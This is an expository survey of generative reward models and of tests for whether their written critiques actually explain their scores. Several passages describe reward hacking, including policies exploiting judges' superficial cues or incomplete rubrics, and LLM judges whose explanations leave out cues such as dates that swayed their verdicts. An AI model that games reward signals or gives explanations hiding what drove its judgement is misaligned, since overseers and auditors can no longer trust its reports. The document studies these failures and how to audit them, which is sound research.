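In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) added a written critique to a scalar reward model. Their model, CLoud, takes a prompt and one response and writes a critique. Its reward head then computes a numerical score from the prompt, the response and the critique. For example, CLoud might write that response A is empathetic but a little long, and score it 1.4. If it writes that response B plays down the loss, and scores it 0.2, the Bradley–Terry formula gives A a 77% chance of being preferred.

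Training has three stages. First, a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, writes a critique of each response in the dataset, and the reward model learns to imitate these critiques. Next, the reward model writes its own critiques of the same responses, which replace the larger model's. Finally, the whole model trains on the labels and the new critiques together, with the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+,c^+)-r(x,y^-,c^-)\big)+\lambda\,L_{\text{critique}}$$

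Here $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the preferred and rejected responses, and $c^+$ and $c^-$ are their critiques. The second term preserves the model's ability to write critiques, and $\lambda$ sets that term's weight.

On RewardBench, a public set of response pairs, CLoud chose the preferred response more often than a scalar model built from the same base, by 4.65 percentage points with 8 billion parameters and 5.84 with 70 billion. The gain was smaller when the reward models picked the best of 16 responses to difficult user prompts. CLoud's picks had a higher win rate against a stronger model's answers than the scalar model's picks did, by 1.84 points with 8 billion parameters and 0.89 with 70 billion.

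Ankner and colleagues used Llama 3.1 405B to produce both the labels and the first critiques, in separate requests. The model compared two responses and chose the better one, then assessed each response separately, listing what was right and wrong with it. The critiques in the training data therefore don't explain why the model chose the accompanying labels.

*Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Critic-RM, a similar design from Meta that doesn't need a larger model. Llama 3.1 70B writes ten critiques of each response, each with a score from 1 to 10. The developers keep a pair only if the preferred response has the higher average score. The model then either summarizes the critiques or selects the best two. Training focuses on writing critiques in the first pass through the data and shifts towards predicting labels in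 the second.

A separate head produces the final reward without using the scores from 1 to 10. The version that selects the best critiques scored 90.5 on RewardBench, compared with 86.4 for a scalar model and 87.6 for a version of CLoud, both trained on the same preference pairs.

Critic-RM filters out pairs where the model's critiques disagree with the label. Some of those labels may be wrong, since Argilla found the UltraFeedback fault by looking for this kind of disagreement. An auditor should therefore ask for the discarded pairs as well as the kept ones.

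Anyone with the saved critique and the exact version of the model can run the reward head again and get 1.4 for response A. But no rule connects the words to that number, so a reader can't work out why the reward was 1.4 rather than 0.9. Changing the critique and scoring the response again is more informative. If replacing the praise with a harsh critique lowers the reward only to 1.3, the head must be relying mostly on the response itself.

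### The probability of a verdict

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, did without a separate head. Their model reads a problem and a proposed solution, checks the solution step by step, then answers the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The reward is the probability that the model assigns to "Yes", averaged over several critiques:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}p(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,c_i)$$

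Here $c_i$ is one of $K$ critiques, where $K$ is usually 32. For the message to the friend, the question would have to be something like "Is this a good reply?" Suppose four critiques of response A lead to probabilities of 0.97, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.08, and the last is low because that critique includes an objection to the length. The reward is the mean, 0.74.

The model learns by next-word prediction from critiques that end in the right verdict and from correct solutions. For grade-school math, another language model wrote the training critiques and was given a correct solution for reference. Zhang and colleagues added the solution because, with only two possible verdicts, a poor critique still has an even chance of ending in the right one. Using the reward model to choose among solutions from Gemini 1.0 Pro raised the share of problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. The reward model also outperformed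 scalar models that predict directly whether a solution is correct.

In one problem, Hulu and Disney Plus cost $10 each, with 20% off for buying both. The solution treats $10 as the price of both together and arrives at $8 for the pair. A scalar model scored this solution 0.999, while the generative model found the mistake and scored it 0.0015.

In another example, the solution contains an arithmetic slip in the equation of a line. The printed critique identifies the slip and ends in "No", but the averaged score is 0.438, about what would result if 14 of the 32 critiques ended in a confident "Yes". An auditor who had saved only the printed critique would think the model had clearly rejected the solution.

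Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, extended the approach to ordinary preferences. Their model, GenRM, compares two responses, writes its reasoning and names a winner. If $p$ is the share of critiques that choose a response over a fixed reference response, the Bradley–Terry model gives

$$r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\text{ref}})=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If 24 of 32 critiques favor response A over response B, $p$ is 0.75 and A's reward is 1.10 higher. A unanimous vote would make the difference infinite, so developers who use this formula have to cap it.

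To train GenRM, Mahan and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write critiques of labelled pairs, then used DPO to train it to favour critiques that reached the labelled verdict over those that didn't. After training on UltraFeedback, GenRM was right on 73.9% of new UltraFeedback pairs, about the same as a Bradley–Terry reward model. On RewardBench, which differs from the training data, it scored 81.9%, compared with 78.9% for the best model without written reasoning.

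The contrast was sharper after training on math, code and logic. GenRM was right on 90.2% of new pairs from the same dataset, compared with about 94% for the Bradley–Terry model. On RewardBench's reasoning tasks, GenRM scored 87.2% and the Bradley–Terry model did worse than guessing.

An auditor who has all 32 critiques can count GenRM's votes and recompute the reward without the model. A reward based on the probability of "Yes" is harder to check, because the text contains the verdict but not the probability. Developers would have to save the probabilities too, or keep the model so that an auditor could recompute them.

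### A score or verdict written in the text

Other reward models write their scores as text, from which a program can extract them. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, which takes a prompt and one or more responses. The model first writes *principles*, which are criteria suited to the prompt and responses. It then uses them to critique each response and score it with a whole number from 1 to 10. The developers repeat this several times, shuffling the order of the responses, and add up each response's scores.

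| Sample | Principles the model writes | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empathy, practical support | 8 | 5 |
| 2 | Brevity, optimism | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | Empathy, honesty | 9 | 4 |
| Total | | 22 | 16 |

Repeated sampling makes the reward less coarse, because the scores from 32 samples can add up to anything from 32 to 320. It also brings in different criteria. In this example, the second critique scores B higher for its brevity and optimism, but the other two critiques outweigh it.

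The principles improve accuracy, but the gain depends on which ones the judge uses. Without principles, DeepSeek-GRM's average over four sets of benchmark results fell from 69.9 to 67.5. On a set of hard chat comparisons, GPT-4o scored 76.1 without principles, 75.9 with its own, and 78.1 with principles from DeepSeek-GRM. An auditor could likewise give a saved set of principles to a second judge to see whether it reaches the same scores.

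DeepSeek-GRM first learns by imitating critiques whose scores agree with the labels. The developers sometimes told the model that wrote these critiques which response was best, and found that it then took shortcuts in its reasoning. They also relabelled part of UltraFeedback because of quality problems. DeepSeek-GRM is then trained with reinforcement learning, where it receives a reward of 1 if it gives the labelled best response the highest score and −1 if it doesn't.

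This is *outcome-only training*, because the reward depends only on whether the verdict matches the label. Scores of 8 for response A and 5 for response B earn the same reward whether the critique praises A's empathy or its punctuation.

DeepSeek-GRM can also use a second reward model, called a *meta reward model*, to predict whether each sample's scores are correct. The developers then add up only the half it rates highest. With 32 samples, this raised the average from 71.0 to 72.8. But the meta reward model is scalar, so it gives no reasons for excluding a critique. If it excluded the second sample in the table, the totals would become 17 and 9, and a reader couldn't tell why the critique about brevity was left out.

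*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) extracts a verdict instead of scores. The model compares two responses, first classifying the task as chat or reasoning. For a reasoning task, it solves the problem and checks both responses against its own solution. For chat, it writes a rubric, assigns a weight to each item and justifies its choices. For example, it might give empathy 50%, practical support 30% and brevity 20%, then discuss both responses and choose response A.

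Although the items have weights, the instructions don't ask for a score on each one, and no program combines them. An auditor can therefore confirm that the text ends in "A" but can't derive that verdict from the weights.

Chen and colleagues asked stronger models, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to write critiques justifying the preference labels, and first trained RM-R1 on those critiques. They then trained it on outcomes alone, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for an incorrect one. Mahan and colleagues had tested a related method, training a model on critiques written to fit a known verdict. Their model did well on new pairs from the training dataset but worse on RewardBench than it had before any training.

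The best version of RM-R1 averaged 81.5 on three benchmarks, compared with 78.8 for the best scalar model. Its whole lead came from RM-Bench, where it scored 83.9 to the scalar model's 70.9. The scalar model was ahead on RewardBench, 95.1 to 90.9, and slightly ahead on the third benchmark, RMB. Another version of RM-R1 beat the scalar model on RMB, 73.0 to 70.5.

### Rubric items and a fixed formula

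A rubric with a fixed formula takes the final step out of the language model's hands. The judge reads the prompt, the response and the rubric, and decides whether the response satisfies each item. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) adds up the points for the satisfied items and rescales the total $s$ to lie between 0 and 1:

$$r=\frac{s-s_{\min}}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}}$$

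where $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest totals the rubric allows. The method applies this to a policy's reasoning on problems with known answers, and combines it with a reward of 1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one. The same formula would work for the messages to the friend.

| Item | Points | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the friend's distress | 3 | Yes | No |
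| Does not play down the loss | 3 | Yes | No |
| Offers practical support | 2 | Yes | No |
| Has fewer than 50 words | 1 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 8/9 = 0.89 | 1/9 = 0.11 |

An auditor can check these rewards by hand and recalculate them under a different rubric without running any model. If brevity were worth 10 points instead of 1, response B would win by 0.56 to 0.44. With the other designs, testing a change in priorities usually requires new judgements from the model.

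The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes several sources for the criteria, including people, another language model and the reward model itself. Some judges assess one item at a time, and others assess the whole rubric in a single pass. In a single pass, a favourable judgement of a response's tone may raise the ratings on other items, so separate judgements are easier to interpret.

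Developers can use an existing language model as the judge without a separate training objective. The results depend heavily on the rubric. For example, Gaebler and colleagues' weighted criteria were less affected by biased labels than standard reward models were. An auditor still needs a critique to see why a response failed a rubric item.

### Accuracy compared with scalar models

Results from different papers are hard to compare because the models differ in size and training data. Liu and colleagues reduced this problem by building several reward models from Gemma 2 27B with data as similar as the designs allowed. They tested the models on benchmarks including RewardBench, RMB and two parts of PPE, one with human preferences and one with tasks with verifiable answers.

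| Reward model | RewardBench | PPE, preferences | PPE, verifiable answers | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar (Bradley–Terry) | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| CLoud | 82.0 | 67.1 | 62.4 | 63.4 | 68.7 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one critique | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 critiques | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 critiques and meta reward model | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

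The scalar model did best on both parts of PPE, with a large lead on verifiable answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that scalar models may detect hidden features of reasoning tasks, while a generative model has to reason well enough to find the mistakes. DeepSeek-GRM did much better on RMB, largely because the scalar model was poor at recognizing harmless responses.

The paper's figures for the scalar model don't quite agree. The reported RewardBench score is 81.7, but the model's scores on the four categories average 87.1. Another scalar model in the comparison has the opposite mismatch, which suggests that someone swapped the two results. If 87.1 is correct, the scalar model's overall average is 70.0, level with DeepSeek-GRM when it writes one critique. DeepSeek-GRM then has a clearer advantage when it writes 32 critiques.

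In mid-2025, a scalar model was ahead of generative models used as judges on RewardBench 2. Most of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts have one correct response and three wrong ones. Malik and colleagues reported a score of 84.1 for Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5 and Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5, even though the researchers tried two prompting methods on each generative model and reported the better result.

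Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the scalar model in math, 89.8 to 77.6. It was furthest behind at spotting responses that drifted off topic, where it scored 80.5 to the scalar model's 98.4. Judges built on current language models would probably do better, but these results show that a small scalar model trained for the task could beat a much more capable general-purpose model.

### Benchmark accuracy and the trained policy

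A more accurate judge may be worse at training a policy, as Malik and colleagues found with scalar models. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested generative judges on short stories. They trained a judge with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 pairs of stories labelled by Reddit votes. On new pairs, it agreed with the votes 79% of the time. It then served as the reference evaluator and labelled the data for smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

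Half of the smaller judges wrote their reasoning before naming a winner, and the others answered immediately. At every size, the judges that wrote reasoning agreed with the evaluator more often on pairs of human-written stories. Raychev and colleagues then used the judges to train policies by DPO on newly written stories. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the judge that answered immediately reached a higher peak rating from the evaluator.

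When the judge and policy each had 4 billion parameters, the policy trained by the judge that answered immediately reached a peak rating of 961, while the one trained by the judge that wrote reasoning peaked at 803. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of this size means the higher-rated policy wins about 71% of comparisons. The rating of the policy trained by the reasoning judge then fell to 501 by step 460, which means it would lose about 85% of comparisons with the version at its peak.

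The written reasoning may not have caused the problem. The two groups of judges also differed in training. Those that answered immediately learned by imitating the evaluator's verdicts, while the reasoning judges were trained only on outcomes. The evaluator also answered immediately and may have shared the preferences of judges trained in a similar way. A limited follow-up with a different evaluator was inconclusive. Neither kind of judge was a scalar reward model, but the judges that answered immediately, like scalar models, left no critique to audit.

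Some of the reasoning judges were more accurate at the end of their training but better at training policies partway through it. A developer choosing a reward model for its critiques should therefore test it by training a policy, and shouldn't select the final version on benchmark accuracy alone.

### Cost and variation between critiques

A scalar reward model scores a response in one pass, while a generative model writes its critique one token at a time. If each reward uses eight critiques of 400 tokens, that is 3,200 tokens per reward, or 320 million for a training run that scores 100,000 responses. Comparing responses in pairs adds more computation, because four responses to one prompt make six pairs, or twelve judgements if the model sees each pair in both orders.

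DeepSeek-GRM can read all the responses to a prompt at once. On the parts of RMB with several responses per prompt, this changed accuracy by no more than half a point compared with judging pairs. When it does read them together, a response's score may depend on the others in the group, so an auditor needs the whole group to reproduce the score.

In April 2025, Liu and colleagues wrote that the computation generative reward models require limited their large-scale use in reinforcement learning. They pointed out that writing eight critiques in parallel takes little longer than writing one, but this doesn't reduce the computation. Even so, NVIDIA has since adopted such models for Nemotron 3 Nano, and DeepSeek has for DeepSeek-V4.

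*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that saves tokens by writing out its reasoning only when that seems necessary. The model first gives a verdict as a single token, and a confidence test determines whether it should reason before answering. It averaged 84.3 across benchmarks and used 22.5% fewer tokens. However, this leaves gaps in the audit trail, because the model writes no critique when it is confident, even if its verdict is wrong.

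Critiques also vary from sample to sample, whereas a scalar model normally gives the same response the same score every time. Liu and colleagues measured how much averaging helped. With eight samples instead of one, DeepSeek-GRM's average rose from 67.9 to 70.6, but CLoud's rose only from 68.5 to 68.8. CLoud's critiques varied a lot, but its scores barely changed. The critiques may have differed mainly in wording, or they may have had little effect on the reward head's output.

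Voting corrects occasional mistakes but not shared ones. If each critique independently has a 70% chance of reaching the right verdict, a majority of five is right 84% of the time. If the chance is 40%, the majority is right only 32% of the time, so extra critiques make the result worse. Critiques from one model tend to share mistakes, which limits how much voting helps. For GenRM, 32 votes added 1.6 percentage points on UltraFeedback and 3.8 on RewardBench.

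### Superficial answers and manipulation

A judge that writes a critique can still reward superficial features. According to *RightDiff*, language models used as judges without further training are prone to stylistic shortcuts because they follow no structured procedure.

Mahan and colleagues give a simple example. A user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. One response is "Dolphin and shark", and the other lists sharks, whales and dolphins. Before any training as a judge, Llama 3.1 8B rates the responses on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, and chooses the second because it has more detail. The added detail is just a third animal, which breaks the user's instruction. After training, the judge takes the requested number into account and chooses the first response.

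The untrained judge's critique at least makes the mistake easy to find, because it repeatedly praises the extra detail. A scalar model with the same preference would output only a score, without that clue.

Scalar models can be manipulated. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight of them on pairs in which one response was good and the other exploited a known weakness. On average, the models preferred the good response in 67.5 to 84.1% of pairs. One model did so in only 21.4% of pairs involving "hedge stripping", the removal of cautious wording. This fits Fein and colleagues' finding that reward models penalize hedging. Larger models weren't reliably more resistant. The study didn't test generative reward models, so it can't show whether they would have resisted better.

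*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* warns that policies may exploit incomplete rubrics or a judge's mistakes to raise their scores without writing better responses. For example, a message could acknowledge the friend's distress, take his loss seriously, offer coffee and stay under 50 words, yet blame him for losing the job. It would score 1.0 under the rubric above, more than response A, because no item mentions blame. An auditor who read the response alongside the rubric could notice the omission and add an item about blame.

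Researchers have tried several ways to make generative judges harder to fool. Raychev and colleagues had their judges compare each pair in both orders and discarded pairs on which the two verdicts cancelled out. This removes many verdicts that depend on position, but a judge that always prefers the longer story would still pass this check. Training on preference labels helped with the ocean animals, but it can also introduce faults. DeepSeek-GRM's performance collapsed in some areas, including harmlessness, when the KL penalty was too weak.

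The largest improvement came from giving the judge a correct answer to compare with, which raised DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy on tasks with verifiable answers from 59.8% to 91.6%. Developers can supply a correct answer for a math problem but not for a message to a friend, which has no single correct version.

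## Testing whether the critique explains the score

The same model can write a critique and give a score without the critique explaining the score. An auditor can test the connection in three ways:

1. Accuracy: are the critique's statements about the responses true?
2. Agreement: does the critique give the reasons that good judges gave?
3. Dependence: would the score change if the reasons changed?

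A critique can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a reward model scores response A, the longer message to the friend who lost his job, higher only because of its length. A critique that praises A's length is accurate and names what the score depends on, but the human judge chose A for its empathy. A critique that praises A's empathy is accurate and matches the judge's reason, but the score would be just as high without the empathy. The score can even depend on a false claim, such as a miscount of A's words.

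### Whether the critique is accurate

The simplest check is to ask a second language model whether the critique is correct. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba tried this while developing RM-NLHF, a method for training reward models on human critiques. They labelled 49 critiques as correct or incorrect and asked three models to do the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched 73% of their labels, GPT-5 mini 49% and GPT-4o mini 27%, so two of the three did no better than random guessing. The sample is small, so each critique changes a model's result by about two percentage points.

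The models were much more accurate (92%, 86% and 73%) when they also had a human critique of the same pair and only had to measure how far its main arguments overlapped with the reward model's. This makes the task easier, but the test then measures agreement with the human critique rather than accuracy.

One example in the study shows why accuracy is hard to judge from the critique alone. A user asks about the causes of the French Revolution. The reward model's critique describes both responses as factually correct and ranks response A higher for its structure. A human annotator also preferred A, but because response B contained historical errors. The verdict is right and the critique sounds reasonable, so a reader who didn't know the history would have no reason to doubt it.

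A critique's accuracy also reveals little about whether the score depends on it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) gave three language models explanations of denied requests and asked whether the reasons were true. The models rated 84 to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5, but these ratings barely predicted whether acting on an explanation would get the request approved (AUC 0.56 to 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing).

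The researchers also asked whether acting on the explanation would work. On this question, GPT-6 Luna reached an AUC of 0.97 and Gemma 4 31B reached 0.92, but Qwen3.8 27B reached only 0.67. The study isn't about reward models, but the same change of question would suit a critique. An auditor can ask whether a more serious version of response B would win, rather than whether B is "too breezy", then write that version and score it.

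### Rationale consistency

Testing agreement with good judges requires a record of what they thought. For reward models, that record is usually the annotators' comments in NVIDIA's HelpSteer3. All the studies in this section that train reward models on human reasons use these comments, so the "good judges" are largely one group of annotators working under one set of guidelines.

In February 2026, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, introduced *rationale consistency*, the share of human judges' separate reasons that a model's own list of reasons recovers. The team, most of whom work on Alibaba's Qwen models, measured it in three steps:

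1. GPT-5 splits the annotators' comments into separate reasons. It keeps those that point to evidence in the responses and drops general impressions and repeats. The team sampled 250 comparisons from each of four areas and kept those with three to seven reasons.
2. The model under test lists its five most important reasons, then gives a verdict.
3. Another language model matches the two lists. Each match scores between 0 and 1, and each reason can appear in only one match.

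The one-to-one rule prevents a broad remark, such as "B follows the instructions better", from counting as several human reasons at once. For $N$ comparisons, the measure is

$$\text{Rationale consistency}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{H_k}$$

where $H_k$ is the number of human reasons for comparison $k$, and $S_k$ is the highest total score that any one-to-one matching can reach.

In one comparison, a user asks for powerful ads for "Tips, play your game in advance to relieve stress", with a "count limit" of 100. Response A is a set of slogans with hashtags. Response B has three labelled options under a heading that gives their length as under 100 characters. The annotators and two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3, preferred B.

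| Human reason | Found by o3-mini | Found by o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A never mentions the product name, "Tips" | No | Yes |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit the ads | No | No |
| A exceeds 100 characters | No | Yes |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | No | Yes |
| Rationale consistency | 0/4 = 0% | 3/4 = 75% |

A benchmark that checks only verdicts would give both models full marks. But o3-mini preferred B for its emoji, its clearly labelled options and the heading about the character limit. These observations are mostly accurate, but o3-mini accepted the heading without checking the length of the ads. The first slogan in A has 119 characters, or 95 without its hashtags. A policy trained against this kind of judge could learn to put "under 100 characters" above text of any length.

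*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* calls this pattern "deceptive alignment", meaning only that the model reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons. The phrase usually refers to an AI system that pretends to share its developers' goals, but nothing in the experiment suggests that o3-mini was trying to mislead anyone.

Wang, Liu and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best scored only about 0.4. Verdict accuracy predicted these scores poorly. Across the whole test, o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash similarly had lower consistency than Gemini 3 Pro.

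The measure seems fairly stable. Matching with a different language model gave almost identical scores, and the models ranked in a similar order on 207 creative-writing comparisons that other annotators had explained. But neither check shows that the human reasons were complete. A model's critique could include a real fault that no annotator wrote down, and it would get no credit. The user who wanted ads could also have meant 100 words, in which case o3's critique and the annotators' reasons contain the same misreading.

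The agreement score doesn't directly penalize false reasons, so a critique can score well and still be partly untrue. A list with three reasons the annotators gave and two invented ones scores the same as a list with those three and two good reasons the annotators missed.

### Spurious correctness

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), also published in February, is stricter and gives each critique a pass or a fail. A language model reads a reference judgement, picks out the factors that decided it, and checks whether the reward model's critique explicitly identifies them. *Spurious correctness* is the share of correct verdicts whose critique fails this check.

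In one illustration, a user says that a presentation went terribly and that they froze in front of everyone. Response A is sympathetic and offers advice in bullet points. Response B explains the role of the amygdala and tells the user to practise more. The reward model chooses A because bullet points are easy to scan, while the reference judgement favours A for its empathy. The model's verdict counts as correct because it matches the reference choice, but as spurious because the reason is different.

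RRM-32B, a generative reward model with 32 billion parameters, shows how much the check can change a result. It chose the right response in 74.7% of the HelpSteer3 comparisons, but 59.0% of those correct verdicts were spurious. The share of all comparisons with both a correct verdict and matching reasons is

$$0.747\times(1-0.590)=0.306$$

Out of 1,000 comparisons, RRM-32B would get 747 right, but its reasons would match the reference in only 306 of those. Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model less than half its size, did considerably better by this measure despite slightly lower accuracy.

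| | RRM-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 74.7% | 74.1% |
| Spurious share of correct verdicts | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| Correct with matching reasons | 30.6% | 44.5% |

Lai and colleagues then used each model as the judge in policy optimization, starting both runs from Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science and mathematics, coding and instruction-following, while the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed. A developer could not have foreseen this collapse from the reward or the judges' accuracy.

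They conclude that the policy learned to exploit the superficial features that RRM-32B rewarded. That is plausible, but the two judges differ in more than their critiques. Qwen3-14B is from the same model family as the policy, and Malik and colleagues found that a reward model more closely related to the policy could train it better despite scoring lower on a benchmark.

A comparison of more judges gives some further support. The share of verdicts that were correct and had reasons that matched the reference correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the trained policies' average performance, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy alone. The comparison still included few judges, two of which Lai and colleagues had trained specifically to match reference reasons.

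The reference reasons also need scrutiny, because Gemini 3 Pro wrote them, judged whether other models' critiques matched them, and was one of the models tested. It had the lowest spurious correctness on all three datasets, at 5.6% on HelpSteer3 and under 2% on the other two. Agreement with its own reasons may explain part of that result, but it can't explain all of it, since GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had fairly low rates on HelpSteer3 (11.7% and 12.5%) when they reasoned before answering.

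For HelpSteer3, Gemini wrote the references by combining comments from three human annotators. For the other two datasets, which contain only labels, Gemini received each label with instructions to explain why the preferred response was better and, if there was no important difference, to justify the label by minor factors such as tone. Gemini therefore produced a reason even when a label was wrong or arbitrary, and a critique that gave a different reason counted as spurious.

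Lai and colleagues had people repeat the matching for 53 of Qwen3-14B's critiques, all from HelpSteer3. Gemini's decisions agreed well with theirs (F1 score of 0.90). This supports using Gemini to judge matches, but it doesn't test the reasons Gemini wrote for the two label-only datasets.

### Experiments that change the cues or the critique

A critique can match every human reason and still have no effect on the score. To find out what affects the score, a researcher has to change a possible cause and see whether the score changes.

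In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (May 2026), Tapwal, Kumar and Maple changed the labels on texts without changing the texts. For most of their tests, a language model wrote two paraphrases of the same summary, so neither was meaningfully better. Five small open models then judged each pair with no labels, with labels naming the kind of system behind each summary, with those labels swapped, and with official-looking but uninformative badges. In a final condition, the models saw the swapped labels first and then the true ones.

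The judges changed their verdicts in 76 to 85% of cases when the true labels replaced the swapped ones. Their explanations changed even when their verdicts didn't. Tapwal and colleagues report a difference of 0.75 to 0.81, on a scale from 0 to 1, between explanations written with and without labels.

The size of that difference is doubtful. Under the paper's formula, 0.75 would require the embeddings of the two explanations to have a cosine similarity of −0.5, which is very unlikely for two short texts about the same summaries. The figure may instead be another measure the paper defines, the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold. It is also unclear how much of the rewriting was an attempt to fit the labels. For three of the five judges, no more than about 10% of the explanations leaned towards the label's description, and uninformative badges led to about as much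 rewriting as real labels. Some of the rewriting may have happened after any change to the prompt.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, have clearer evidence that explanations leave out what influenced a verdict. They gave six larger models 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts. In one test, they labelled one response as dating from 1950 and the other from 2025, then swapped the dates. GPT-4o's choices on factual questions shifted by 30 percentage points towards whichever answer had the newer date, and Claude 3 Haiku's choices on creative texts shifted by 71 points. Neither model mentioned the dates when explaining these choices.

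Some judges mentioned the dates more often. On the factual questions, Qwen3-235B did so in 57% of its explanations and Gemma 3 27B in 46%. Their choices still shifted by 32 and 37 points, so mentioning a cue didn't stop it from affecting the verdict. On creative texts, the two models mentioned the dates in 5% and 0% of explanations.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced it. For example, the later date might make a judge look harder for up-to-date facts, which might then decide the verdict. A judge can also mention a hint only to reject it. Leaving out a hint still matters to an auditor, who could have read every explanation from GPT-4o without learning that the dates had any effect.

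AI agents that investigate before they judge have a similar weakness. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports that a note asserting an earlier verdict shifted their judgements far more than a neutral note of the same length did.

These results are also difficult to apply to reward models. Tapwal and colleagues' basic prompt and Marioriyad and colleagues' prompt both asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation couldn't have produced the verdict. A generative reward model usually writes its critique first. To test whether the critique affects the verdict, a researcher has to alter the critique.

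Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, did this by cutting the written reasoning short. Their models solved puzzles rather than judging responses. The researchers stopped the reasoning after each token, made the model answer at once, and compared the probability of its final answer at that point, $p_k$, with the probability after the full text, $p_T$:

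$$\text{Causal importance}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,\,p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL term. The same test would work on a critique. If a reward model assigns response A a final probability of 95%, an earlier point where it assigned 50% contributes 0.14 to the average (using natural logarithms), while a point where it assigned 94% contributes only 0.0002. An average near zero means the model would have given the same verdict without the critique.

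Yu and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only correct answers. The causal importance of the written reasoning fell on 19 of them and ended below 0.1 on 18. Where the reasoning mattered least, training the model to answer without it raised accuracy about as much as training with it. Training reward models only on verdicts also rewards only the final output, so their critiques could lose their influence in the same way.

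There is less direct evidence on trained reward models. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) comes closest to the right experiment, using a generative reward model that reasons in internal vectors instead of words. The researchers edited a criterion in the rubric for 398 pairs, and the model's preference moved towards the response that the new criterion favored. The shift was large enough to raise a 50% chance of preferring that response to 99%. They then restored the original rubric but supplied the vectors that the model had produced under the edited one. The shift was still large enough to raise a 50% chance to 94%, so the verdict did depend on the reasoning, but an auditor cannot read reasoning in this form.

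*IRPM* (2026) removes the critiques from a reward model that writes ordinary ones, and the model's average on two benchmarks fell by 2.4%. Writing critiques therefore helps somewhat, but this doesn't show that the reasons in a particular critique determined the score given with it. *IRPM* also describes asking GPT-5 to infer scores from critiques alone. Even if GPT-5 inferred every score correctly, the model could have produced the score first and then written a critique to fit. CLoud's scores barely changed when its critiques varied, which is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

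The measurements of rationale consistency and spurious correctness compare critiques with references, so they also don't show whether a critique explains the score. To test this, an auditor with access to the model could replace the reasons in a critique, keep the responses the same, and compute the score again. The auditor could also edit the response, as He and colleagues did to test explanations from a separate model. If a reward model's critique lists empathy as a strength of response A, removing the empathy should lower A's reward.

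### Training on verdicts and reasons together

In Wang, Liu and colleagues' experiments, outcome-only training lowered rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21 on HelpSteer3 and from 0.24 to 0.17 on creative writing. The share of reasons in which the model praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Careful checking had little effect on the reward, so the model did less of it.

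To remedy this, Wang, Liu and colleagues multiply the reward for the verdict by a reward for the reasons. The verdict scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reasons are scored by their average precision, which is higher when the matching reasons come early in the list. In the ads example, o3's three matches would score (1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75 if they came first, but (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5)/4 = 0.36 if they followed two unmatched reasons. The reasons from o3-mini would score 0, even though its verdict was right. Unmatched reasons at the end of the list don't lower the score, so this reward does little to discourage a false claim that comes last.

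Training with the combined reward raised rationale consistency to 0.37 on HelpSteer3, but only to 0.25 on creative writing, barely above where it started. The larger reward model averaged 84.6 on two benchmarks, compared with 80.3 with outcome-only training. A policy trained with the combined-reward version scored 69.1 for creative writing on Arena Hard, compared with 62.0 for a policy trained with the outcome-only version. Both parts of the reward were necessary. When the team rewarded only the reasons, the model began to give verdicts that contradicted them.

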